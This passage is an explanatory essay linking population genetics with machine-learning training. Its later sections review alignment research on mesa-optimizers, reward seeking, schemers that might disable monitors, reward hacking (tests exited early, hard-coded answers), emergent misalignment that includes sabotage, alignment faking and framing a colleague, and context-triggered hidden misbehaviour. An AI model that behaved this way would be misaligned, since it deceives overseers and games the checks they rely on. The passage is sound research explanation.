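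Frank likens gradient descent to Fisher's way of isolating selection, in which gene frequencies change while average effects stay constant. But he also says that Fisher's average effects are taken over the gene interactions present in the population, and a gradient involves no such population. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, had already allowed for this difference by arranging learning methods along a spectrum, from local methods that use information from a single set of parameter values to population methods that average over many sets. When all members of a population are nearly alike, regression slopes such as Fisher's become gradients.

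His equations show a second difference between selection and simple gradient descent. Selection changes an average by a slope multiplied by a variance. The formula for an allele's change in frequency, pq(w_A − w_a)/w̄, has this form because pq is the variance in whether a randomly chosen copy is A. The same fitness advantage therefore changes an allele's frequency about 25 times as fast at 50% as at 1%. Simple gradient descent instead multiplies the slope by a step size that the programmer chooses, so a parameter can move even though no alternative version of it exists.

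Frank places the most common form of training between the two ends. Stochastic gradient descent calculates the gradient on a random batch of examples at each step, and he says that averaging over the batch makes it a "quasi-population method". But the average is over examples that all go through the same network. A biological counterpart would be testing one genotype in many environments. Adam, a popular refinement, also uses gradients from earlier steps, when the parameters had somewhat different values, so it does average over a few past parameter settings.

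### Sex and good mixers

Alleles encounter so many backgrounds because sexual reproduction keeps reshuffling them. Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues proposed in *A mixability theory for the role of sex in evolution* (2008) that this reshuffling affects which alleles succeed. They used the term mixability for a measure of how well an allele performs across different combinations. In their simulations of a standard population-genetic model, selection in the presence of sex consistently favoured mixability.

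A made-up example shows why. Each organism has one allele at locus A and one at locus B, and the nine combinations have these fitnesses:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| A2 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| A3 | 0.80 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Suppose all nine combinations start equally common. Without sex, offspring inherit their parent's combination unchanged, and A1B1 takes over because it is the fittest. If sex reshuffles the alleles completely every generation, A2 and B2 spread because they do best on average. The population ends up with only A2B2, whose fitness is 1.10, compared with 1.20 for A1B1. Simons Foundation's *Why Sex* (2010) describes the same contrast in the researchers' simulations, where an especially fit pair took over without sex, and two alleles that did well with many partners spread with it.

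Livnat and colleagues point out that mixing well helps an allele only while the population is still changing. Once every organism has B2, only an allele's performance with B2 matters. The outcome also depends on the starting frequencies. If A1 and B1 had each begun at 60%, with the other alleles at 20% each, A1 would usually have been paired with B1 and would have won even with sex.

Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues argued in *Sex, mixability, and modularity* (2010) that sex is the reason genes have separate effects on fitness at all. If they are right, these separate effects are partly a result of evolution, and an average over genetic backgrounds leaves out less in sexual species than Mayr feared. This is only a tendency, and the sickle-cell allele is an exception.

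Their work also led to a formal comparison with a learning algorithm. In *Algorithms, games, and evolution*, Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2014) showed that when fitness differences are small, the equations for selection in sexually reproducing populations match those of a repeated game between genes, played using the multiplicative weights update algorithm. This algorithm assigns a weight to each of several options. After every round, it multiplies each weight by 1 + η × payoff, where η sets how strongly payoffs change the weights, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to one.

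If two options have equal weights and payoffs of 3 and 1, an η of 0.1 raises the better option's weight from 50% to 1.3/2.4, or 54%. An extremely large η raises it to 75%. *Making the most of potential* shows that in this limit, for any weights and payoffs, each new weight is the old weight times the option's payoff divided by the average payoff. If the weights are allele frequencies and the payoffs are fitnesses, this is the formula p' = p w_A / w̄.

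In *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution*, Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2012) equate an allele's payoff in the game, its mixability, with its average fitness. The algorithm therefore uses the same number that Wimsatt called bookkeeping. This shows only that the number is enough to update allele frequencies, which the critics never denied.

The comparison has other limits. According to *Game changing mutation*, Chastain and colleagues don't show that the process settles down or that fitness always rises. Barton, Novak and Paixão remark in *Diverse forms of selection in evolution and computer science* that, depending on one's perspective, the equivalence could explain why natural selection is so effective or why the algorithm is.

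Asexual reproduction is closer to ordinary gradient descent than sexual reproduction is. The LessWrong post *Selection for selectability inductive biases in evolution* compares population genetics with machine learning and concentrates on asexual populations as the most similar case. This fits the difference over backgrounds, because a network's parameters, like an asexual genome, are passed on as a complete set, in their case from one training step to the next.

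### Dropout and evolution strategies

Some training methods do try a parameter with different settings of the others. According to *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution*, mixability theory helped motivate a key advance behind the 2012 leap in deep learning (the training of networks with many layers). The description fits dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a network at each training step.

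Suppose that two parts contribute amounts a and b to an output that should be 1, so the loss is (a + b − 1)²/2. If a is 0 and b is 1, the loss is zero and ordinary training changes nothing. Now suppose dropout switches off each part half the time. When a is on, its gradient is 0 if b is on and −1 if b is off, which averages to −0.5. Training therefore raises a, although b alone already gave the correct output. The change in a depends on its effect both with and without b, much as the success of a mixable allele depends on its effect with different genetic partners.

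Without the rescaling that programmers normally add, both parts settle at 2/3. The gradient for a is then +1/3 when b is on and −1/3 when b is off. These average to zero, so the average again hides two opposite effects, this time from different settings of another parameter.

Evolution strategies average over whole networks. A program makes many variants of a network, measures how well each performs and moves the parameters towards those of the better variants. Engineers use such methods when they can measure performance but can't calculate a gradient. In the example where the model should make ab equal to 1, suppose that half the variants have a = 0.1 and half have a = −0.1, and that b is independently 0.5 in 70% of them and −0.5 in the rest:

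| | Variants with b = 0.5 | Variants with b = −0.5 | All variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss if a = 0.1 | 0.451 | 0.551 | 0.481 |
| Average loss if a = −0.1 | 0.551 | 0.451 | 0.521 |
| Slope of loss on a | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.2 |

The two values of a are like rival alleles, and the slope of −0.2 is a regression coefficient like Fisher's average effect. Following this slope would raise a, although this would make 30% of the variants worse. The averaging objection applies here as it does to alleles. In practice, the variants usually cluster around one central setting, so opposite values of b are both common only when the central value of b is near zero.

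Frank describes how a popular evolution strategy, CMA-ES, approximates such a slope. It ranks the variants and averages the differences between the best ones and the current centre, weighting better performers more heavily. It also adjusts how widely the variants spread in each direction. Natural selection, by contrast, tends to use up the variation it depends on, because fitter types replace the others.

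But a method can resemble evolution without averaging over backgrounds. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) studied a procedure with only one network. At each step, a program adds a small random number to every parameter. It keeps the mutated network if the loss has not risen. If the loss has risen, it keeps the mutated network with a probability that shrinks as the rise gets larger, and otherwise goes back to the old one. They proved that for very small mutations, the average of many independent runs follows gradient descent.

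This works even though every parameter changes at once and the program measures only the total effect. The other parameters' random changes are as likely to help as to hurt, so over many trials they don't favour either direction for a. Dawkins gave the same explanation for reshuffling crews. The signal is weak, however. Suppose that a is 0, b is 0.5, mutations are typically about 0.1 in size, and a rise of 0.1 in the loss still has an 82% chance of acceptance. On average, a then rises by 0.005 per step, a twentieth of the size of a typical mutation.

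There is only one network, so each mutation starts from a single setting of the other parameters, and in the limit of small mutations the result is the ordinary local gradient. Whitelam and colleagues add that more elaborate methods, such as those using populations of communicating networks, don't correspond to simple gradient descent.

### One score for a whole answer

Reinforcement learning of language models raises the oarsmen problem with tokens in place of genes. A model writes an answer one token at a time, drawing each at random from probabilities it calculates from the question and the text so far. A person or program then scores the finished answer, often with a single score for the whole, and training makes choices that led to high scores more likely. A common method subtracts the average score for that question and applies the difference to every token, whether the token was the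 decisive step or a comma.

Suppose a model answers an arithmetic question eight times and gets it right four times. Four answers open with "Certainly", which has no effect on the arithmetic, but three of those four happen to be right. If right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, each token in a right answer gets a credit of +0.5 and each token in a wrong answer gets −0.5. "Certainly" averages +0.25, so training makes it more likely. Chance alone would give "Certainly" at least this much credit about 24% of the time. With 8,000 answers, the success rates with and without "Certainly" would typically differ by only about one percentage point.

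More answers help because tokens are drawn at random, much as treatments are assigned at random in an experiment. If many answers are identical up to some point and then differ in one randomly chosen token, a difference in their average scores that persists as more answers are added is an effect of that choice. Geneticists can make the same kind of comparison because parents pass alleles to their children at random.

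The effect still depends on what the model usually does next. Suppose the model can either guess, which works 40% of the time, or set up an equation, which it solves correctly 30% of the time. Training will discourage equations, but if the model later learns to solve 80% of them, training will encourage them. Similarly, a German speaker's record in Dawkins's story depended on the rest of the pool.

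Tokens differ importantly from alleles in that a network can make a token likely in one context and unlikely in another, whereas an allele has no control over which body it is in. The word "not" may improve one answer and ruin the next, but these effects don't have to cancel. They cancel only to the extent that the same parameters control the word in both contexts and therefore receive opposing gradients, as t did.

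Engineers can measure a token's effect more precisely by having the model finish an answer many times from the same point, both with and without the token. If 60 of 100 continuations are right with the token and 45 of 100 are right without it, its estimated effect is 15 percentage points, including any effect on what the model writes next. Doing this for every token in a long answer would take far more computation than scoring the answer once.

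## When saying that training optimizes something explains nothing (2019 to the present)

People often say that training "optimizes" a model for a good score, meaning a low loss or a high reward. They can mean any of three things:

- The training procedure lowers a loss or raises a reward.
- Training favours parameters, circuits (parts of a network that work together on some task) or behaviours that score well.
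- The trained model itself pursues the score.

Training improves the score by construction, because programmers derive the update rule from that score, though a run can still go wrong if, for instance, its steps are too large. Many different networks could reach the same score, so we can't tell which of them we have just from knowing that training worked.

Saying that training favours what scores well is just as uninformative if "favours" only means that high-scoring behaviour became more common. It becomes a causal claim when someone says that a particular behaviour spread because it earned reward, and that claim can be false. In the earlier example, there was selection of the word "Certainly" but not selection for it, because training made the word more likely even though it did nothing to improve the arithmetic.

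To say that the model pursues the score is to predict that it will choose a high score over the intended task when it can't achieve both. If the model chose the task instead, the claim would be false.

None of the researchers discussed below applies Sober and Lewontin's argument to training, though some of them reason in a similar way.

### Learned optimizers

Evan Hubinger and colleagues supplied much of the vocabulary in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). On their account, a learning algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible parameters. A neural network is an optimizer only if it also searches through options of some kind, such as possible plans, guided by an objective. They call the learning algorithm the base optimizer and such a network a mesa-optimizer.

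They deny that a system is an optimizer just because its behaviour maximizes some objective. The small balls in Sober's toy reach the bottom without searching for a way down. A network could likewise consist of habits that scored well in training. Or it could search for plans, but for plans that achieve something that merely accompanied a high score. (Whether the searcher would be the network or a persona it simulates is a separate dispute.)

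*Two notions of a goal* similarly distinguishes the success metric that shapes an agent from the target states the agent pursues. The difference is clearest after training ends, because the agent still chooses actions but the metric no longer shapes it.

### Reward and whatever accompanies it

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner defined a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. The definition doesn't require a search inside the network, so one could test whether an agent meets it by observing behaviour alone.

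Turner argued that reinforcement learning would not generally produce agents of this kind. He considered the objection that training selects agents with high reward, and answered that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, agents that seek red objects get as much reward as agents that seek the goal.

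Adding a button that delivers reward gives three possible agents:

| What the agent pursues | Reward in training | Goal repainted blue, red object elsewhere | Button gives reward, goal no longer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 1 | Goes to the goal | Goes to the goal |
| Red objects | 1 | Goes to the red object | Goes to the goal |
| Reward | 1 | Goes to the goal | Presses the button |

Nobody could tell from the training rewards which of the three agents they had. Geneticists have a similar problem when they try to work out three genotype fitnesses from two allelic fitnesses, but they can sometimes solve it by waiting for the allele frequencies to change. More training in the same environment wouldn't distinguish the agents, because all three would keep earning a reward of 1. To tell them apart, one has to move the red object or offer the agent the button.

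Turner also appealed to evolution. Natural selection favoured organisms that left many copies of their genes, yet it did not produce organisms whose main aim is to do so. So one can't infer that selecting agents for something yields agents that pursue it. *Two notions of a goal* considers the evolutionary comparison unhelpful for its own distinction, because people acquire most of their targets by learning during their lives. Turner's logical point still holds, since a single counterexample defeats the general inference. But as he acknowledged, it shows only that the inference is bad, and some agents might pursue reward anyway.

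Turner's positive argument is less secure. He held that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. A robot that earns reward by putting away trash has mostly been processing information about trash, so training strengthens those computations. The argument works best for an agent that starts out knowing nothing about reward. A language model has usually read about rewards, and about AI systems that seek them, before reinforcement learning begins. Turner wrote that he had not yet tried to analyse that case.

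He also saw how a broad range of tasks might favour reward-seeking. Skill at mazes or sonnets helps with only one kind of task, but thinking about reward could help with both. An allele that performs well with many partners has the same kind of advantage under sexual reproduction.

### Predicting motives from what training selects

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioural selection model (2025) is meant to predict an AI's motives from the behaviour that training rewards. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, restates it. The basic unit is a "cognitive pattern", a part of the AI's computation that drives its actions. Those actions have consequences, such as a passed test and then a high reward, and some of these give the pattern more influence over the AI that the developer eventually deploys. The model predicts that the patterns most likely to have this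 influence are the ones whose actions in training do most to bring it about.

Three sorts of pattern fit that description. Fitness-seekers pursue reward, or influence in deployment, for its own sake. Schemers pursue influence as a means to some other long-term goal. Kludges are collections of narrower aims that worked in training, such as making tests pass and flattering the user. All three could behave identically in training. In deployment, a schemer might disable the systems that monitor it, while a kludge would be unlikely to adopt any elaborate new strategy.

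The theory is more than bookkeeping because it traces the steps from an action to selection, and so predicts the effects of interventions. For example, if a developer repairs a faulty test, fooling that test will no longer help a pattern spread. Evidence that patterns that did badly in training regularly ended up controlling deployed systems would count against the theory.

But we can't determine which of the three sorts of pattern produced a behaviour just from knowing that training selects it. The follow-up stresses this and adds that the theory omits the effect of an AI's own reflection, which might be the main cause of its motives. It also predicts that motives will change after deployment as AIs communicate and remember more.

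The distinction matters for reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers didn't intend. For example, a coding model might write a program that exits before any test can fail. This behavior alone doesn't show whether the model is trying to get reward, trying only to make the tests pass, or repeating a learned trick out of habit.

### The same answers after a different prompt

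Researchers can hold the trained behaviour fixed and change its context. In 2025 two groups did this with a method both called inoculation prompting. Before training a model on examples of unwanted behaviour, they added an instruction to the examples that asked for that behaviour. They then tested the model without the instruction.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths solutions written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Ordinarily the model learned both habits and carried them over to other topics. The results changed when the same solutions were used but an instruction came before every training example. When the instruction was "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals, it answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

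Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, which leaves less pressure on the model to change in general. To see how this could work, suppose a model chooses between Spanish and English, and the training answer is in Spanish. With the usual loss, the gradient on the log-odds of Spanish, the number that controls the choice, is the probability of Spanish minus one. If that probability is 1% without the instruction and 99% with it, the gradients are −0.99 and −0.01, so the instruction makes the push towards Spanish 99 times weaker. It doesn't make capitals more likely, so the push towards capitals remains.

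The content of the instruction matters. Tan and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced this misalignment, although the models still wrote insecure code. A similar prompt that mentioned code but not flaws in the code didn't help.

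Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small Qwen model entirely on programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the trained model wrote more correct solutions and fewer hard-coded ones than a model trained without that instruction. Instructions that more strongly brought out the unwanted behaviour before training usually worked better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 across four comparisons. The method can be sensitive to wording. In a test of whether models agreed with users' wrong answers, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective.

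Both the ordinary and the inoculated model can end training with a low loss on the same answers, so the final loss doesn't predict how either will behave without the instruction. Training scores Spanish answers as responses to particular prompts, and describing the score that way resembles Sterelny and Kitcher's proposal to give an allele a separate fitness for each partner. But their proposal recovers information that an average had hidden. The inoculated training set contains no Spanish answers without the instruction, so there is no separate score for that case to recover. Predicting what the model will do without the instruction requires knowing how it generalizes.

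### Reward hacking with and without permission

Inoculation in reinforcement learning is harder to interpret, because the model produces its own answers and a new prompt can change them. Anthropic's main study of it is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). The researchers taught models about possible hacks through prompts or synthetic documents, then trained them on coding tasks from Anthropic's production environments. As Jose and Stastny (2026) recount in *Shallow Beliefs*, models that learned to hack also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. When a system prompt presented hacking as acceptable during training, the models still hacked but didn't become broadly misaligned.

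Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B and 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The prompts described ways to cheat. For some runs they added a statement that hacking was acceptable, such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". They also tried to convey the same idea by first training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with being aligned.

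They then averaged ten measures of misalignment. One, for example, tested whether the model would frame a colleague for breaking the law when this would expand its own role. Among models that had learned to hack, the results were:

| Training | Average misalignment in each run |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Reinforcement learning with a prompt that permits hacking | Close to models that never learned to hack |
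| Documents that approve of hacking, then reinforcement learning | 0.37 to 0.55 |

The first and third groups ended up hacking nearly every time, and so earned nearly the same reward, but their misalignment scores didn't overlap. The documents had seemed to work, since before reinforcement learning the models trained on them spoke well of reward hacking and defended it when challenged. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an association between hacking and misalignment that the model already had. Documents that introduced a new association, between hacking and particular ethical views, did steer what the model later learned.

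The experiment used one model and four or five runs per condition, so the exact scores may not generalize. It still shows that a large difference in what a model has learned can be invisible in a record of rewards.

The reward does provide a good causal explanation of the hacking itself. Because the tests were wrong, an honest solution failed and a hack passed, so anyone who knew how the scoring worked could have predicted that training would encourage hacking. They could also have predicted that repairing the environment would prevent it. Models that Jose and Stastny trained on a version without the loopholes didn't learn to hack, and their misalignment stayed low.

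Knowing the reward isn't always enough to explain what a model learns, because training can't reinforce an action that the model doesn't try. In a 2026 replication at the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained two Olmo and two GPT-OSS models on synthetic documents about hacks (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). The Olmo models then learned to hack during reinforcement learning, but the GPT-OSS models did not, although hacking would have earned them reward too.

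### Replications that disagree

Golechha and colleagues also found misalignment that was much less consistent than what Anthropic had found. In one Olmo run, the model framed its colleague in 65% of trials, but its average over all the misalignment tests was only 12.8%, and most runs scored lower. The results depended on the size of a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. With a larger penalty, models still learned to hack, but they more often claimed in their reasoning to be solving the problem honestly, and they showed less misalignment elsewhere.

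Jose and Stastny report that inoculation gave no measurable benefit in their experiments. A reader of the original post pointed out that a prompt inviting the model to hack had produced the highest average misalignment. A reply under the post by Golechha and colleagues agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much from this.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov found an even clearer contrast with Anthropic's result. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on a wider variety of coding tasks without first teaching them about hacks. Both models learned to hack frequently, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before it began. Neither became broadly misaligned, although supervised training could make both of them so. A prompt that strongly condemned hacking lowered the reward only briefly before the models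 went back to hacking, without ever mentioning the prompt.

Yudelson and Ivanov's results also bear on whether the models were pursuing reward. The models did best on tasks like those in training, whereas a general drive for reward should have produced fairly even gains on every test where a score could be gamed. In a maze task, a model could have searched the files for the reward function and exploited it. It rarely looked, but it succeeded when it did. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models had mostly learned a collection of tricks, with only a slight preference for using them.

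That seems to be the most natural reading, though a model could want reward and still be bad at finding it. They also note that their training may have been too short or too narrow to produce a stronger drive. A cleaner test would offer a model an obvious choice between reward and a completed task, as Turner's definition requires.

### Behaviour that appears only in some contexts

Averaging over a trained model's answers can also hide misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for poisoned fish dishes and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to their standard questions. But when they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. If one user in a hundred mentioned fish and 5% of the answers to those users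 were misaligned, the overall rate would be only 0.05%, which a test of ordinary conversations could easily miss.

They found the same thing after inoculation. Models that had seemed aligned misbehaved when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt in form, even if it meant the opposite. The problem was smaller when the training answers came from the model itself or included its reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic uses the method. These results suggest that inoculation often makes bad behaviour depend on context without removing it.

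*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two small Qwen models hacked nearly every time under the prompt used in training and almost never without it. Whether one calls these models hackers depends on which prompts one averages over, but their behavior under each prompt is clear.

Later, Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replaced the English instruction with a newly invented token, which they deleted before deployment so that no user could type the trigger. In one comparison, they trained a Qwen model on reckless advice about extreme sports. After a version of ordinary inoculation, typing the English instruction made 32% of the model's answers to unrelated questions misaligned. With the invented token, the figure was 0.1%.

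Africa and Holmes found that their method hides the behaviour rather than deleting it. When they gave an attacker access to the parameters, an automated search for prompts brought back much of the behaviour in one model and some of it in another, but not in Qwen. They compared their method with one that directs unwanted learning into separate parameters and then removes those parameters. Both methods can produce a model that answers ordinary prompts well, but only the second tries to remove what produced the bad answers.
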